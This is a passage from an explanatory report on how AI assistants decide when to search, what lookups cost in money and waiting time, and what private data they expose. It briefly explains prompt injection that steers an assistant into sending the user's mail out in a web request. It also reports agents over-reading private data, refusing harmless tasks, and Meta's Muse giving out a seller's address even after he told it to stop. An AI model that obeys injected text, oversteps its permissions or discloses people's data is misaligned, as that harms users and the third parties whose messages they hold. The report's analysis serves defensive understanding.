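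They then let the classifier decide when to search. Mistral, which had never searched, now searched for 73% of the terms, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Qwen3-30B-IT's search rate fell from 95% to 68%, and its score dropped by only 0.01. The same classifier therefore corrected both a model that searched too little and one that searched too much. When the researchers limited searches to 40% of the terms, the classifier matched or beat every open model's own choices. This comparison slightly favors the classifier, because it could reserve searches for the terms that needed them most, while the baseline kept each model's first searches until it reached the limit.

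A model that needs help may not benefit from a particular tool, though. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, the classifier made Mistral use a calculator for 43% of the problems instead of 5%, and accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.43. A second classifier, which tried to predict whether the tool would help, did little better than the models' own choices. Wu and colleagues explain that need depends only on the model and the question, while benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. The formula for the value of a lookup requires a forecast of this benefit.

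### Guessing from memory

Figures on guessing give some idea of the opposite error, failing to look something up when needed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as business, law, health, science and software, and includes a "hallucination rate" that shows how often a model guesses. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, only partly right or declined. A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

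| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published three weeks earlier. All the models ran at high or maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more readily than the older GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon more readily than the older Argon.

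A model can guess often and still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra gets more questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Out of every hundred questions, Carbon gets 58 right and about five wrong, and Argon gets 48 right and about two wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 48, which implies about 65 right and 17 wrong.

Which of these models is best depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, Carbon comes first, Opus second and Argon third. In the earlier worked example, where a wrong answer loses four times as much, Carbon and Argon each average about 0.40 per question and Opus averages slightly below zero, so a user relying on a model's memory alone would do better with a model that declined every question than with Opus.

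The test measures recall, so a model that answers wrongly in it might have searched first in a product. But an assistant has to detect a gap in its knowledge before it can decide to fill it. A model that answers wrongly half the time when it lacks the right answer either has no signal of the gap or doesn't act on it. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models have the signal and don't act on it at least some of the time, since their classifier found information about the need for a lookup that the models' own reports left out.

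### Knowing when to stop

Once a model starts searching, it also has to recognise when the search has stopped helping. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising that a result is useless from acting on that recognition.

The researchers used questions that each required two facts, and paired each question with ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The model had eight actions, each of which could be a search, a keyword lookup or its final answer. The researchers then broke the search tool in different ways. In some runs it returned unrelated paragraphs throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked at first and then failed. A model that always gave up early would therefore miss some answers, while one that never gave up would waste all eight actions when the tool never worked.

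After the model received each result, the researchers asked it whether the result was useful or useless. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so the question could not affect what the model did next.

The study tested seven agents. Four were open models running without a reasoning mode: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Two were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The last was Search-R1, a model trained specifically to search.

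The models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them then searched again. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, and five of the seven agents answered at most 7%.

Some models would have gotten more questions right by answering after five useless results in a row instead of continuing to look things up. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It answered only one when allowed to continue, but got 114 right from memory when made to answer immediately. The three smallest open models were right 15–17% of the time if they answered at that point and at most 7% of the time if they continued.

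The models may have kept searching because they expected it to help, but they did not follow their own estimates of whether it would. Zhang and colleagues asked them to estimate their chances of success if they answered straight away and if they searched further, and the estimates erred in different directions from model to model. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering straight away at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them.

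The models may have lacked information about the task, so the researchers supplied several pieces of it, one at a time. The table gives the results for the three smallest models.

| Change | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two barely changed. Qwen3-8B often answered before the tool had a chance to recover |
| A stated limit of eight actions, with a countdown | Mostly waited for the last action and then answered |
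| The same limit plus a price of 0.05 per call, against 1 for a right answer | Still waited for the last action |
| An instruction to answer after five useless results in a row | Llama-3.1-8B partly obeyed. The other two answered early, whatever they had judged |
| A running count of useless results | Did not stop on the count |
| Software that leaves answering as the only option after five useless results in a row | Stopped when the evidence called for it |

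The countdown raised success about as much as the enforced rule did, and considerably more for Qwen2.5-7B. To find out what the models were responding to, Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to sixteen actions. With the countdown, the small models then answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many calls to the broken tool but were not right any more often. Under the enforced rule, they answered at the same action as before.

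A second comparison used two sets of cases at the same step. In one set, every result so far had been useless. In the other, an earlier result had been useful but the latest was not. A model that stops because of accumulated bad results should answer more often in the first set, but all four open models, unaided, answered slightly more often in the second. This pattern held when the researchers repeated the test on 300 new questions.

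The enforced rule raised average success across conditions from 0.50 to 0.60 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.26 to 0.33 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.45 to 0.47 for Qwen3-8B. A crude program that called a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well as the model's own judgement, though unrelated paragraphs are easy for such a program to detect.

The researchers gave the models a slower backup search tool that worked and told them to consider it when the main one wasn't useful, with mixed results. The two Qwen3 models switched after the first bad result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Its success rate was 0.05, compared with 0.50 when the main tool worked. An assistant that searches the wrong inbox and never tries the right one would fail in much the same way.

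Larger models did somewhat better, but Qwen3-32B still answered after five useless results on only 19 of 284 questions (7%). Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. When the tool was broken throughout, the rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success from 0.40 to 0.51. Across all conditions, the gain was only about two points and could have been chance, since the researchers tested the model on just 100 questions.

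The evidence for frontier models is therefore thin. The gap between judging and acting isn't confined to small models, since Haiku shows a large gap and Sonnet 5 a smaller one. But the study did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and they may not keep searching as persistently as Qwen3-8B. Real tools also tend to fail in less obvious ways than returning paragraphs about something else. When Zhang and colleagues used misleading paragraphs on the right topic, the models recognized 84–97% of them as useless and, after five in a row, answered 2–23% of questions. The experiment also rewarded an answer from memory even when the model had no support for it. A real assistant could tell the user that the search was failing, which would often be better.

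### Both errors in one model

A model can look up too much and too little at once, as GPT-5.5 did in Wu and colleagues' test. When it could choose whether to search, it searched for 32% of the terms, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight. Yet it scored 0.85, the same as with no search at all. It made some searches that didn't help and skipped others that would have. Telling it to search less would reduce the unhelpful searches but make it miss more of the useful ones, and telling it to search more would do the opposite.

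An assistant can also make both errors, searching too little and too much, because starting a search and stopping it are separate decisions. It may guess the name of a chief executive without checking, then run ten searches for a restaurant's opening hours because the first page it found was out of date. No study has yet measured both decisions in the same current model, so we don't know how often this happens, but nothing in the evidence suggests that a model prone to one error avoids the other.

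Changing a setting can also turn one error into the other. When Zhang and colleagues broke the tool completely, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on only 11% of questions with its reasoning mode off, but on 97% with it on. Answering from memory is better when the tool never works, but reasoning mode also made the model stop too soon when the tool recovered after two failures. In that case, it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

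For the same reason, telling a model to be more or less thorough is an imprecise fix. Models often contain a usable signal, such as a hidden state that predicts whether a search is needed or a correct judgement that a result is useless, but their actions depend on something else, such as the wording of the question or the number of actions left. Making the actions depend on that signal, through training or a rule in the surrounding software, could reduce both excessive and missed searches, as the classifier did when it made Mistral search more and Qwen3-30B-IT search less.

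## What does investigating cost in money and waiting?

Each lookup tends to cost more than the one before, because the model retains nothing between steps. After each search, the software resends the whole conversation to the model, including every earlier result, and the developer pays for all of it.

Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and question come to 3,000 tokens, and each result adds 2,000. That is slightly less than the 2,500 that Anthropic's *Pricing* gives for an average web page. With one lookup, the model reads 3,000 tokens, requests the search and then reads 5,000, which makes 8,000 in all. With ten lookups, one after another, it reads 3,000, then 5,000, then 7,000 and so on up to 23,000, which makes 143,000. Ten times as many lookups therefore mean about 18 times as much reading. For n lookups, the total is

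tokens read = (n + 1) × (S + n × R ÷ 2)

where S is the number of tokens at the start and R the number each result adds. Once n is large, doubling the number of lookups nearly quadruples the reading.

The order of lookups matters too. A research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate. The model reads the paper ten times if the assistant opens it in the first of ten lookups, but only once if the assistant opens it in the last. Very long inputs can also cost more per token. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens, a threshold that three such papers would exceed.

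### What caching does to the bill

Developers can avoid most of the cost of rereading through prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processing of the text so far and charges much less to reuse it. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million tokens of ordinary input for Claude Opus 5.5, $5 per million to read new text and store it for five minutes, and $0.20 per million to reuse stored text. Each web search cost another cent. At these prices, the example works out as follows.

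| | One lookup | Ten lookups | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 8,000 | 143,000 | 18 times |
| Reading, without caching | 3.2 cents | 57.2 cents | 18 times |
| Reading, with caching | 2.6 cents | 13.9 cents | 5 times |
| Search fees | 1 cent | 10 cents | 10 times |

With caching, reading for ten lookups costs only about five times as much as for one, partly because both totals include the same one-time charge for the first 3,000 tokens. The cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of lookups, but at a twentieth of the ordinary price, it would take about 50 lookups to exceed the cost of reading everything the first time.

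On cheaper models, the search fee matters more than the cost of reading. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so the cached reading for ten lookups would cost 7 cents, while the searches would still cost 10 cents. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the reading would cost less than half a cent. Switching to a small model therefore saves a developer little if the assistant searches too often.

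The table leaves out the cost of the text the model writes. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning and requests at each step, ten lookups add 11 cents at Opus prices, nearly as much as the cached reading. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that the model can skip this reasoning at steps that only process a tool result, so the added cost may be lower.

An assistant can also lose the cache halfway through. If it stops to ask the user something and the reply takes ten minutes, a five-minute cache will have expired. Changing the effort setting between steps can have the same effect. In Anthropic's demonstration, the model had to process and store 3,546 tokens again. Losing the cache just before the last step of the ten-lookup investigation would add about 10 cents.

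These sums are small for one user, who may pay a flat subscription and never see them. For a company that handles a million such requests a day with Opus 5.5, making ten lookups per request instead of one adds about $200,000 a day at list prices, even with caching.

### One at a time or all at once

Investigating affects the user mainly by making them wait. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), a study of how to speed up agents, measured a median of 4.9 seconds per step for GPT-5.4 on questions that require combining several facts. At that pace, one lookup takes two steps and about 10 seconds, while ten successive lookups take eleven steps and about 54 seconds, not counting the searches themselves. For a user who values their time at $30 an hour, the extra 44 seconds is worth about 37 cents, which is more than the extra reading and search fees.

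*Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports a similar pace for the open model Kimi K2.5, which made 42 tool calls in 238 seconds on difficult research questions. Neither figure comes from a current assistant answering everyday requests, so five or six seconds per step is only a rough guide. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* covers current models, but it uses benchmark tasks and calculates the time per task from how fast a model writes.

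An assistant can shorten the wait by requesting several lookups in one step, so that the user waits only for the slowest one. Fewer steps also mean fewer tokens, as *W&D* (2026) points out. In the example, the model reads 26,000 tokens (3,000, then 23,000) if it makes the ten lookups together, and 143,000 if it makes them one at a time. *CHART* (2026) measured the saving by training two search agents from the same model on the same data. Both made about eleven searches per question, but the one that searched step by step read 67,000 tokens, 2.5 times as many as the parallel one, and was less accurate.

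Some lookups can't run together. If a user asks, "When does the restaurant where I'm meeting Priya close?", the assistant has to check the calendar to find out which restaurant it is before it can look up the hours. Models also differ in how well they handle parallel calls. On one group of tasks in the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), switching to parallel calls made GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, 64 seconds faster on average and raised its success rate from 31.9% to 34.9%. The same change made Llama 4 Maverick 71 seconds slower and cut its success rate from 13.8% to 7.5%.

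The main drawback of launching several lookups at once is that the assistant can't cancel the others when the first succeeds. In the earlier hotel booking example, searching the downloads folder first, and the mail only if needed, cost 0.045 on average. Searching both at once would cost 0.06 and would open the mail every time, even in the 30% of cases where the folder held the answer.

*Explore Before Committing* found that extra searching can raise costs much more than waiting time. Kimi K2.5 made three and a half times as many tool calls but took only 31% longer when it had to pursue several possible answers in parallel on every question. Its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 63.3%. A version that branched only when it judged this necessary made slightly fewer calls and reached 66.7%. Users would notice little of the extra searching because most of it happens at the same time, but whoever pays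 for the calls would notice the higher bill.

Developers can save more time with tool-call speculation, in which software predicts the model's next call and makes it while the model is still reasoning (*Speculate While You Reason*, 2026). If the prediction is right, the result is already available. In *Speculate with Memory*, the small model GPT-4.1-mini made the predictions, and each correct one gave GPT-5.4 a head start of about three seconds. A wrong prediction doesn't change the answer, but it still costs money, and if the call was a search of someone's mail, the software has read that mail unnecessarily.

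For most short requests, it makes sense to do all the clearly necessary lookups at once, such as reading both plumbers' quotes, but to wait for the first result when it might make the second lookup unnecessary.

### How people experience the wait

People don't always mind waiting if they can see work being done. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 118 people search for the same flight on two simulated travel sites. One gave results instantly, and the other took 30 or 60 seconds to return the same flights and prices. When the slow site showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it to the instant one after a 30-second wait, and 23% after 60 seconds. When it showed which airlines' sites it was searching and the fares it was finding, 62% preferred it after 30 seconds and 63% after 60.

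In another experiment, everyone waited 30 seconds and saw the same best flight, but some were told that the site had searched 3 sources and others 36. The number of sources had no significant effect on how highly people valued the service, but they valued it more when they saw the search happen. Buell and Norton attribute this increase to gratitude. They argue that people who saw effort felt that the company had worked for them, and so valued the result more.

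The effect reversed when people disliked the result. On a simulated dating site, participants who instantly received a match with an unattractive photograph rated the service 3.24 out of 7, while those who first watched the site search for 15 seconds rated it 2.47. But someone who asks an assistant a factual question often can't see that the answer is wrong, so a visible search may still raise their opinion of it.

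A more recent experiment found that a delay can improve people's opinion of a chatbot even when the chatbot shows no work. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing or advice tasks to do with GPT-4o's help. The software held each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, against 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20. They also found the replies less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem.

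These differences are small, and the delay had no significant effect on trust or frustration. The participants were paid to take part and had no deadline. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes is likely to be less patient. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may see a slow answer to a factual question as a failure, and Buell and Norton doubted that Google's users would be happy with a 30-second wait.

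People also tolerate less delay in faster conversations. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked with virtual characters that took 1.5 to 6.5 seconds to reply. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and less engaging, and 31 of the 54 participants preferred the fastest one. A six-second delay may seem thoughtful in a written chat about a career change but awkward in a conversation closer to speech.

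Developers who judge an assistant by user ratings therefore risk rewarding it for looking diligent. In the worked example of the value of a lookup, checking a second source raised accuracy from 98% to 98.5%, too little to justify the check. A user who watched the assistant check might still rate the answer more highly, even if the second source only repeated the first. Tan and colleagues discuss a deliberate form of this, "performative deliberation", in which software uses hesitation or slow pacing to make people overestimate how much it has reasoned. They suggest that developers might sometimes slow replies to encourage reflection, but should be open about it or let users control the pace.

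Progress messages are still useful if they report real work. A user whose meeting is in their personal calendar can see from "Searching your work calendar" that the assistant is looking in the wrong place, and stop it. The number of sources searched is much less informative, and Buell and Norton's participants barely took it into account.

### When more reading makes the answer worse

Extra results can also lower the quality of the answer, because models tend to perform worse as their context grows. Researchers call this "context rot", and it can make a model forget instructions, according to Anthropic's guide to its coding assistant, Claude Code.

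*LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with growing contexts, gives examples of how this happens. One agent, looking for products that met certain requirements, fetched the first page of a catalogue. None of the 100 products listed there qualified, but the output was so long that the agent mistook it for the whole catalogue and concluded that no suitable product existed. Another agent was told to follow the format of an existing file but never opened it, and wrote its results under different column names. A crowded context can therefore make a model stop before it has looked in the right place, which is the error that extra searching should prevent.

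Other evidence suggests that length alone does limited harm. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared models given only the tool descriptions they needed with models given 128, most of them irrelevant. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points when models called tools normally, and rose by 5.5 points when they called them by writing code. Each condition had 31 tasks, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The irrelevant tools also came from unrelated fields, which probably made them easy to ignore.

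Results from a real search are harder to ignore because they tend to resemble the answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) criticises context-management methods that focus on length and neglect quality. For short requests, quality probably matters more. Ten lookups in the running example produce 23,000 tokens, about 2% of a million-token window. But if the user asks when they are meeting Priya, those tokens might include last month's meeting, an email proposing a time that Priya later declined, and an invitation from a different Priya. Each is a plausible wrong answer that the model wouldn't have seen if it had stopped after reading tomorrow's calendar entry.

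*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) groups the usual remedies into three kinds. Compaction replaces earlier text with a summary, trimming deletes some of it, and isolation gives part of the work to a separate model with its own context. Anthropic recommends isolation for investigations that involve reading many files, because the main model then receives only a summary. But the second model's reading still costs money, and a summary can omit an important detail. Compaction and trimming also reduce the savings from caching, which applies only to text that the software resends unchanged.

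Removing text carelessly can be worse than leaving it in. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined agent software that discarded a third of all tool results while the context window was 93% empty. The software chose what to delete by position, regardless of usefulness. When the agent could get the information another way, the loss caused extra work but didn't lower accuracy. An assistant running such software might read the right calendar entry, lose it, and have to look it up again.

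## What private information can an investigation expose?

An assistant usually needs to read only one calendar entry to answer "When does my meeting with Priya start tomorrow?" If it also searches the user's mail, the results may include a clinic's letter about a scan tomorrow, a message in which Priya describes her divorce, and a group email with a dozen strangers' phone numbers. The answer is "ten o'clock" either way, so the user can't tell from it how much the assistant read.

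### Where the text goes

When a tool returns the clinic's letter, the software adds it to the model's context window. With most commercial assistants, this sends the letter to the company that runs the model, where other people may see it. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots came across users' real names and other private details. Those users had typed in the details themselves, but a mailbox search adds information the user never typed and may have forgotten, some of it written by people who have never used the assistant.

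The company may also keep the letter in its logs, and the assistant may save part of it as a memory. Disconnecting the mailbox later doesn't necessarily delete either copy. OpenAI lets users stop its "always on" agents, called dots, from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what an agent has already received (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). Stored conversations can also leak. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta suspended a chat-sharing feature in its agent Muse in October 2026 after researchers accessed 6,800 chats, some containing internal company documents.

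An assistant can also reveal private details through its own searches. Suppose it has read the clinic's letter and looks up the route from the oncology clinic to Priya's office to check that the user can get there in time. That search discloses the clinic to the map service. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a study of the personal data in agents' tool calls, found unnecessary items in every field, with the fewest in legal work (2.75 per call). Health details appeared in queries about travel, work and money. Software that rewrote each call before sending it removed most of this exposure, cutting the study's exposure score from about 14 to 0.59 without making any task fail. The remaining data was needed for the tasks, such as passengers' names on a flight booking. A web address can expose private data in the same way, as an example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows.

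Finally, the assistant's answer may include private information it found while investigating. A reply such as "At ten, an hour after your scan" is helpful on a private screen but unwelcome when a loudspeaker reads it out in an open-plan office.

### Strangers' text in the same context

A model receives its instructions and its search results as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish them. Someone who controls a web page can exploit this by hiding instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions might direct the assistant to put the user's recent messages into a web request. If the assistant has read only a calendar entry, the attacker can obtain little more than the time of a meeting, but if it has read the user's mailbox, the attacker can obtain a letter from a clinic.

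Reading the web page before the mail doesn't help, because the page is still in the context when the assistant reads the mail. The mailbox is also a source of untrusted text, since anyone can email the user. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes data that an agent didn't need as "one careless action or one attack away" from a leak. Developers can reduce the danger by having a separate model without access to the private data read the web page, but not reading the mail is the surest protection.

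### Two standards for private data

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. This standard is called data minimisation.

How strict this is depends on who defines the purpose. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", which could justify keeping almost anything. With agents, the purpose can instead be the task the user authorised. For the question about Priya, the task is to find the start time of one meeting, which requires the calendar entry but not the mailbox. If the calendar shows no such meeting, a search for Priya's latest messages becomes necessary too. The paper also warns that it is hard to work out from an ordinary sentence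 exactly what data a task requires.

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed another standard, contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting the information came from. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that a flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. All five must fit the norms. For example, a clinic may send a user a confidential letter about the user's own health. If the assistant passes the same facts to the user's employer, the recipient and the terms change, and the flow breaks the norms of medical care even though the facts are true and the user owns the letter.

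The two standards often agree, but not always.

| Flow | Necessary for the request? | Fits the norms of its setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Start time, from the calendar to the user | Yes | Yes |
| The meeting's agenda, from the calendar to the user | No | Yes |
| The clinic's letter, from the mailbox to the AI company | No | Depends on what the company does with it |
| Priya's divorce, from her email to colleagues who want to know why she moved the meeting | Yes, if the user asked the assistant to explain | No, if she wrote in confidence |

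The third row is the hardest to judge by Nissenbaum's standard. A mail company already stores the letter, and few people object because they think of the company as a carrier. An AI company that processes the letter and then deletes it plays much the same role, but one that lets contractors read it does not. Data minimisation rules out the search in both cases because the calendar already holds the answer.

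Data minimisation is easier to apply before a lookup, when the assistant doesn't yet know what a letter contains or on what terms someone sent it. Contextual integrity is more useful once the assistant has read the letter and must decide whom to tell. An assistant needs both principles because a task can require a fact that someone else wants kept private.

### Tests of what agents reveal

Most privacy tests for agents measure only what the agents reveal. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks using working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and the software site GitLab. Each task came with an invented chat, email thread or note containing the information the agent needed, along with sensitive details it didn't need. In one task, an agent had to approve a code change based on a chat between colleagues. It did so, but its comment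 also mentioned that one of them would soon be away.

A judge model checked the text of every action for such details. Agents built on three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo, leaked something in 25–46% of tasks. Agents built on two Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked something in 10–12%. When the researchers added worked examples and a warning about irrelevant details, the six agents' leak rates fell to 6–18%, but each agent's task completion rate fell by two to six percentage points, mostly because it refused harmless tasks.

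A model's answers to questions about privacy predicted its behaviour poorly. When researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether it could share a detail, it judged correctly 89% of the time, but it kept such details private in only 54% of tasks. Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better in the tasks (88%) than on the questions (82%).

Leaks were most common in long pieces of writing. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A one-line answer about Priya's meeting would therefore probably reveal little, even if the assistant had read a lot to produce it. The test can't show whether agents read more than they needed, because the researchers gave each agent the whole chat or email thread at the start.

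### Tests of what agents read

*PrivacyPeek* measures what data agents read. Its 1,182 invented cases cover 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and education, and each can be solved without reading the sensitive data. For example, an agent that needs two laboratory results can request only those results, or it can request the patient's whole record and also receive a national identity number and home address. The researchers counted a case as over-reading if data from outside the task's minimum scope reached the agent. They tested ten models, five of them also with an added privacy instruction. The table shows six of the ten.

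| Model | Tasks completed | Over-reading | With a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 28% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 7% | Not tested |

The instruction helped, but more than half of the over-reading remained in every model tested. Labels such as "confidential" inside the data were even less reliable. After each task, the researchers removed the agent's tools and asked a question meant to draw out the sensitive fact. Five of the ten models disclosed it noticeably more often when the data carried a label. GPT-5.1 disclosed it less often, but its reasoning showed that it had recognised the label and read the data anyway.

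In 6.6% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read data it didn't need but revealed none of it, either in its answer or under questioning. A test that checked only outputs would have missed these cases. *PrivacyPeek* also reports that another 2026 benchmark, AgentSCOPE, found far more violations by auditing the whole process than by checking outputs, and that they occurred mostly when tools returned data.

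These rates come from cases designed to tempt the agent to over-read, so they don't show how often assistants do so in ordinary use. Under the strict definition used, an item is necessary only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it, so reading something merely for confirmation counts as over-reading. Checking the mail for a late change to Priya's meeting would count, even if changes are common enough to make the check worthwhile.

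*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used requests closer to everyday ones, such as "check my balance" or "When is my next appointment?" Agents answering the second might also fetch medication lists or test results. The researchers wrote 720 requests in eight fields, decided which tools each one strictly required, and counted the calls that seven models made beyond that minimum. The models averaged about 0.7 extra calls per request. DeepSeek-v4-Pro called 2.39 times as many tools as necessary, the most of any model. DeepSeek-v3 called the fewest, at 1.18 times, but it also missed the most required tools.

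Wording made the largest difference. The researchers wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all requiring the same tools. Models made almost exactly the minimum number of tool calls for the precise versions and about 2.7 times the minimum for the vague ones. "When does my meeting with Priya start tomorrow?" is therefore safer than "What's happening with Priya?", although both may need only the calendar.

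The paper offers a simple account of why models over-read. If an unneeded call costs U and missing a needed one costs M, an agent should make a call when the probability that it is needed exceeds

U ÷ (U + M)

An agent that treats missing a needed tool call as nine times as bad as making an unneeded one will call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. If the unneeded call exposes private data and is therefore three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%. The researchers don't claim that models calculate this, but the formula fits the results for vague requests, which make more tools look as if they might be needed.

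Models were also asked to review their own plans for the moderate and vague requests. Having them justify each call by the user's words increased the exposure of personal data by 9%, since they found a reason for nearly every call. Having them then delete the calls they couldn't justify cut exposure by 43% compared with no review, but they made 89% of the necessary calls instead of 94%.

*PrivacyPeek*'s newest models date from late 2025, and *OverAct* tested only models from Chinese developers, so neither study shows how much the leading American models of late 2026 read.

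### The keyboard and the Signal message

The best-known privacy failure of a consumer agent so far came from disclosing information, not from reading too much. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's newly released Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and, when he arrived, wrote "yep I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it. The buyer waited outside the building for 20 minutes with his wife and daughter.

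Robb had entered the address himself as the pickup location, and Muse hadn't searched for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. When Muse asked for permission to handle his Marketplace messages, he had also chosen "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", thinking it would still check with him before accepting an offer. David Singleton of Meta replied publicly that in similar cases the company had found that Muse was following direct instructions and asking properly for permission. But after Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, it gave the address to five of the friends he had asked to test it.

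This was a failure of disclosure, and limiting what Muse could read would not have prevented it. It didn't clearly violate data minimisation, because a buyer who collects a keyboard needs an address. Contextual integrity explains the problem better, because sellers normally give out their address after they have accepted an offer and agreed a time, and Robb had done neither.

In a second case, the problem was the information Muse gathered. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. Paul (2026) reports in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. On an Android phone, Muse read the text through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and settings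 meant for people with disabilities. Meta called the reported problems isolated incidents and said Muse can enter other apps only with explicit permission, but one of its employees found that Muse had notification access by default. As far as is known, nobody but the recipient saw the sister's message, so checking only whether Muse disclosed private information would not have revealed the problem.

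An agent's output can also suggest a leak that never happened. During a chat about fishing conditions, Muse told another employee the balances of two bank accounts he had never discussed with it. According to *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), Meta attributed messages like this to hallucination, though Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. Only a record of what the agent read could show whether a leak occurred.

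### Does more personal context help?

One objection to this restraint is that an assistant that knows more about its user gives better answers and asks fewer questions. This is partly true. For example, an assistant that has read the user's mail might know that Priya moved the meeting last night. Constant questions also weaken privacy. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives warned at Muse's launch that people who have to approve every small action start approving without thinking.

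The benchmarks suggest that most extra reading doesn't bring this benefit. People judged 340 of the extra calls in *OverAct* and considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. They wanted none of these calls when the request was precise and 16% when it was vague, so the objection is stronger when the user hasn't said exactly what they want.

In *PrivacyPeek*, models that completed more tasks tended to over-read more. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half the over-reading, so a capable agent doesn't have to read everything it can access. Restraint still has a downside, since the review step in *OverAct* deleted necessary calls.

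An assistant can keep much of the benefit of investigating by starting with the narrowest source and widening the search only when it has a reason. If the calendar shows no meeting with Priya, or two at different times, the assistant can search only her messages from the past few days. It can also remember a useful fact without keeping the email it came from.

The objection also rests only on the user's interests. A user may be willing to give up their own privacy for convenience, but their mailbox is full of other people's messages. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, describes the worry that Muse will build a memory of its users' friends, family and contacts. Priya wrote to a friend about her divorce, and the friend wanting a better assistant doesn't mean Priya consented to it reading her message.

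## What can an investigation change, and how much access should it use?

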